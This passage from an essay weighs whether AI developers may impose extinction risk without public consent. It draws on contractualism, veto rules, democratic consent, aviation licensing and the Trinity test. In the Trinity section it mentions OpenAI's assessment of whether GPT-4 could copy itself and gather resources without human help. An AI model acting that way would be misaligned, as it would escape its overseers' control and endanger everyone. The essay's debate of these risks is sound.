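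Rüger rejects Frick's view because of cases like the following. A villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which has thinner glass than the rest. He will either shoot the hostage in the weak box dead or fire at the other 25, who will survive but be left disfigured, at 9.5 on the ten-point scale. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists would spare her, because death is far worse than anything the others face. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one, each hostage has an expected score of 9.62 if the villain shoots the one and 9.52 if he fires at the 25. Frick's view now favours the killing, and Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should matter.

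This is a serious problem for a risk that is sure to kill somebody, such as that of a vaccine given to a million children. It matters less for a risk of extinction, where either everyone lives or everyone dies. Rüger would rather amend an older version of contractualism, which considers the complaints people will have once the outcome is known. That version would choose the paralysing vaccine, because the other is practically certain to kill some child. It would probably be no more lenient towards someone who gambles with every life at once.

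### A veto for everyone

If imposing a risk required the consent of everyone it affects, almost nothing would be permitted. In Hansson's example, one resident vetoes another's car, and the second vetoes the first's coal fire. Häggström agrees that the medical rule of informed consent doesn't carry over to large engineering projects. If each person could opt out, a single refusal would stop the project for everyone, and technological progress would halt. Otherwise, some people will bear the effects without having agreed to them.

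This defeats the demand for unanimous consent, but it doesn't follow that permission is unnecessary for every risk. The need for permission depends partly on the size of the risk. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to do in 1914, yet nobody needs the world's permission to cross one. Hansson reports that the thresholds usually proposed for a negligible risk of death are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and that proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. He presents these as levels people accept, without claiming they are right.

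An exemption for risks below one in 10,000 would cover most everyday technology. The 10% estimates from Hubinger and others are a thousand times higher. A developer who honestly put the risk of extinction at one in a million could claim the exemption. Häggström calculates that even this risk means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product, but he does not say that such a small risk is always wrong.

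### Deaths during a delay

Some of the 170,000 people who die every day might live if AI produced cures in time, and none of them has agreed to wait. Suppose one passenger in the taxi is having a heart attack and another is a healthy child. The driver endangers the child by jumping the bridge and the patient by stopping, so either choice may kill someone who would have refused it. The lack of consent therefore can't settle the matter on its own.

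Endangering people is still different from failing to rescue them. A developer who doesn't build superintelligence leaves the sick no worse off than a student does by choosing law over medicine, but if he builds it and it kills them, they die of something he made. A government that bans the work can't say it merely failed to rescue the sick, because it stops someone who is willing to help them, and it owes them an explanation.

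On Frick's view, the explanation would compare what individuals stand to gain and lose. Suppose that waiting five years would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. A child with 75 years left would lose four years of life expectancy from an immediate launch, not counting any years that AI would add whenever it came. A man with two years left, to whom new medicine could give another 20, would gain 1.6 years from the launch if the medicine had a one-in-ten chance of reaching him in time, so the child would have the stronger claim. If the chance were one in two, the man would gain 8.8 years and have the stronger claim.

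Delay therefore needs to be justified too, but that is a poor argument for letting developers decide. Whether it is justified depends on how quickly cures would arrive, and a company that wants to launch has a strong incentive to be optimistic about that.

### What people would have agreed to

In the imagined case of perfect equality, a defender can argue that asking permission would be a formality, because the developer would take only gambles that everyone else would also have taken.

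Hansson doubts that imagined agreements can justify imposing a risk. Philosophers have debated what rules people would choose for society under uncertainty, and they have found no single way of handling risk that everyone would adopt. If everyone did handle risk in the same way, he adds, the justification would come from that shared rule, and the imagined contract would add nothing. The defender's argument has this weakness, because saying that everyone would have agreed only repeats the example's assumption that the gamble is good for each of them by their own standards.

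Outside the example, people's attitudes to risk differ, and somebody has to decide whose should count. A doctor who operates on an unconscious patient relies on what the patient would have wanted because the patient can't answer and the operation can't wait. But most people can answer for themselves about the risk from AI. The doctor also has little to gain from guessing wrongly, whereas a developer who concludes that the public would have said yes can carry on with his work.

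### Asking the public

Häggström proposes collective democratic consent instead of a veto for each person. He argues that this would require elections in which the risks of AI were central to the campaign and voters were well informed about them, and in August 2025 he saw neither condition met. He thinks companies would owe people this say even if their systems never killed anyone, because success could disrupt every part of the labour market and radically change society.

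Under this proposal, people who vote against AI development and lose would still have to live with the danger. Democracies already decide about dams, power stations and wars this way, and few people think one objector should be able to stop a dam. But a majority could vote to put an unfair burden on a minority, so Hansson's requirement of a fair system would still be needed.

National borders are a harder problem, because most of the leading companies are American and Americans make up about 4% of the people human extinction would kill. Häggström wants strict regulation in the United States first and binding international agreements soon afterwards. Such agreements would be an imperfect form of consent, because some of the governments signing them don't answer to voters, but they would represent far more people than a company's board does.

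At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote one of the standard textbooks on AI, said it was a complete failure of duty for governments to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). The player in Russell's version still points the revolver at his own head, as in the ordinary game, but the same bullet would also kill everyone else.

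Russell was less harsh about the executives. He believes that the head of each main AI company wants to "disarm", but that investors would remove anyone who did so alone. NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is Russian Roulette With Humanity, Warns Top Researcher* adds that he looks to world leaders to act together. His claim about what the executives privately want is hard to check. If he is right, government limits would give them something they want as well as protect the public. Russell had made a similar complaint in September 2023, when he asked an audience whether they would board an untested plane and said even sandwiches were "much more regulated than AI systems", according to Fortune (2023).

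Häggström writes that polls suggest a "silent majority", at least in the West, for slowing the race to superintelligence. He relies on two news reports, one about Americans in 2023 and one about the British in 2025. These results count against a developer who claims that people would obviously have agreed to the risk, but a general wish to slow down doesn't show how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. Someone who tells a pollster that AI should slow down might change her mind on hearing that the delay would postpone a treatment for her husband, and someone who favours rapid progress might change his on hearing Hubinger's estimate of the danger.

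To test consent, pollsters would have to tell respondents the risk, the benefits and what would be lost by waiting, and then ask whether they would go ahead. Even a large majority in favour would not be a democratic decision, because respondents cannot debate the terms or withdraw their approval later.

### Pilots need a licence

Airline pilots share the danger of a crash with their passengers, but governments still require them to hold a licence, pass regular medical examinations, prove their skill in simulators and rest between flights. A pilot who badly wants to live can still be tired, ill or out of practice. Very occasionally, a pilot is suicidal. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner deliberately flew it into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

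Aviation rules also provide a kind of permission. Passengers accept the risk of flying when they board, but people living under the flight path make no such choice. Instead, they elect a legislature that sets the terms on which planes may fly over their homes and can tighten those terms if too many crash. This is a modest version of the collective consent that Häggström wants for AI. The public is in a similar position with AI development, except that no legislature has yet set equally thorough terms for building superintelligence.

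Lawmakers wrote many aviation rules after studying crashes, which was possible because each crash killed only a tiny share of the public. If AI might kill everyone, the public would have to decide on what terms to permit its development before any such disaster happened.

### The Trinity test

On 16 July 1945 American scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test they called Trinity. Some of them had earlier worried that the explosion might set off a nuclear reaction in the air and burn up the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the laboratory that built the bomb, had considered this "terrible possibility" by 1942, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. He took the problem to the physicist Arthur Compton, who had hired him, as Becker Medical Library's *Oppenheimer* recounts. (In Christopher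 Nolan's film he goes to Einstein.)

Several physicists concluded from their calculations that the atmosphere could not ignite. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, says in an interview in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* that he was completely certain of this. Before the test, he says, he worried only about whether a component he had helped to design would work.

The scientists would have died with everyone else, and they examined the danger before going ahead, much as we would expect from the shared-exposure argument. But they didn't ask the public, which didn't know the project existed.

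Häggström thinks they went ahead with doubts unresolved. He quotes a report by three of the physicists, which found ignition very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The report is dated 1946, the year after the test, so it is weak evidence of what the people in charge had read beforehand. Häggström compares the 1946 report with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources without human help. The GPT-4 report also called for further research, but OpenAI released the model anyway.

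Compton is often said to have set a limit on the risk he would accept, but accounts disagree about the number. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that he would let the project continue only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports that he approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Both trace the figure to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. The words "slightly less" fit better with a calculation that came in just under a limit Compton had already set, which favours the Nautilus version. Either way, the number comes from a conversation 14 years after the test, and it is hard to reconcile with Bethe's certainty that ignition was impossible.

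With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, Compton's limit of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. A 10% risk of extinction is more than 30,000 times that limit. Buck also quotes Compton as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". If the quotation is accurate, he was prepared to lose the race to an enemy he dreaded rather than exceed his limit.

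Germany, the rival whose bomb the scientists had feared, surrendered two months before Trinity. The war with Japan continued, but the usual excuse for not consulting the public, that a debate would have told Germany about the bomb, no longer applied. If Bethe was right to be certain, there was no risk of extinction to ask about. But if Buck reported him correctly, Compton believed there was a small risk and accepted it on behalf of people who didn't know that anyone was deciding.
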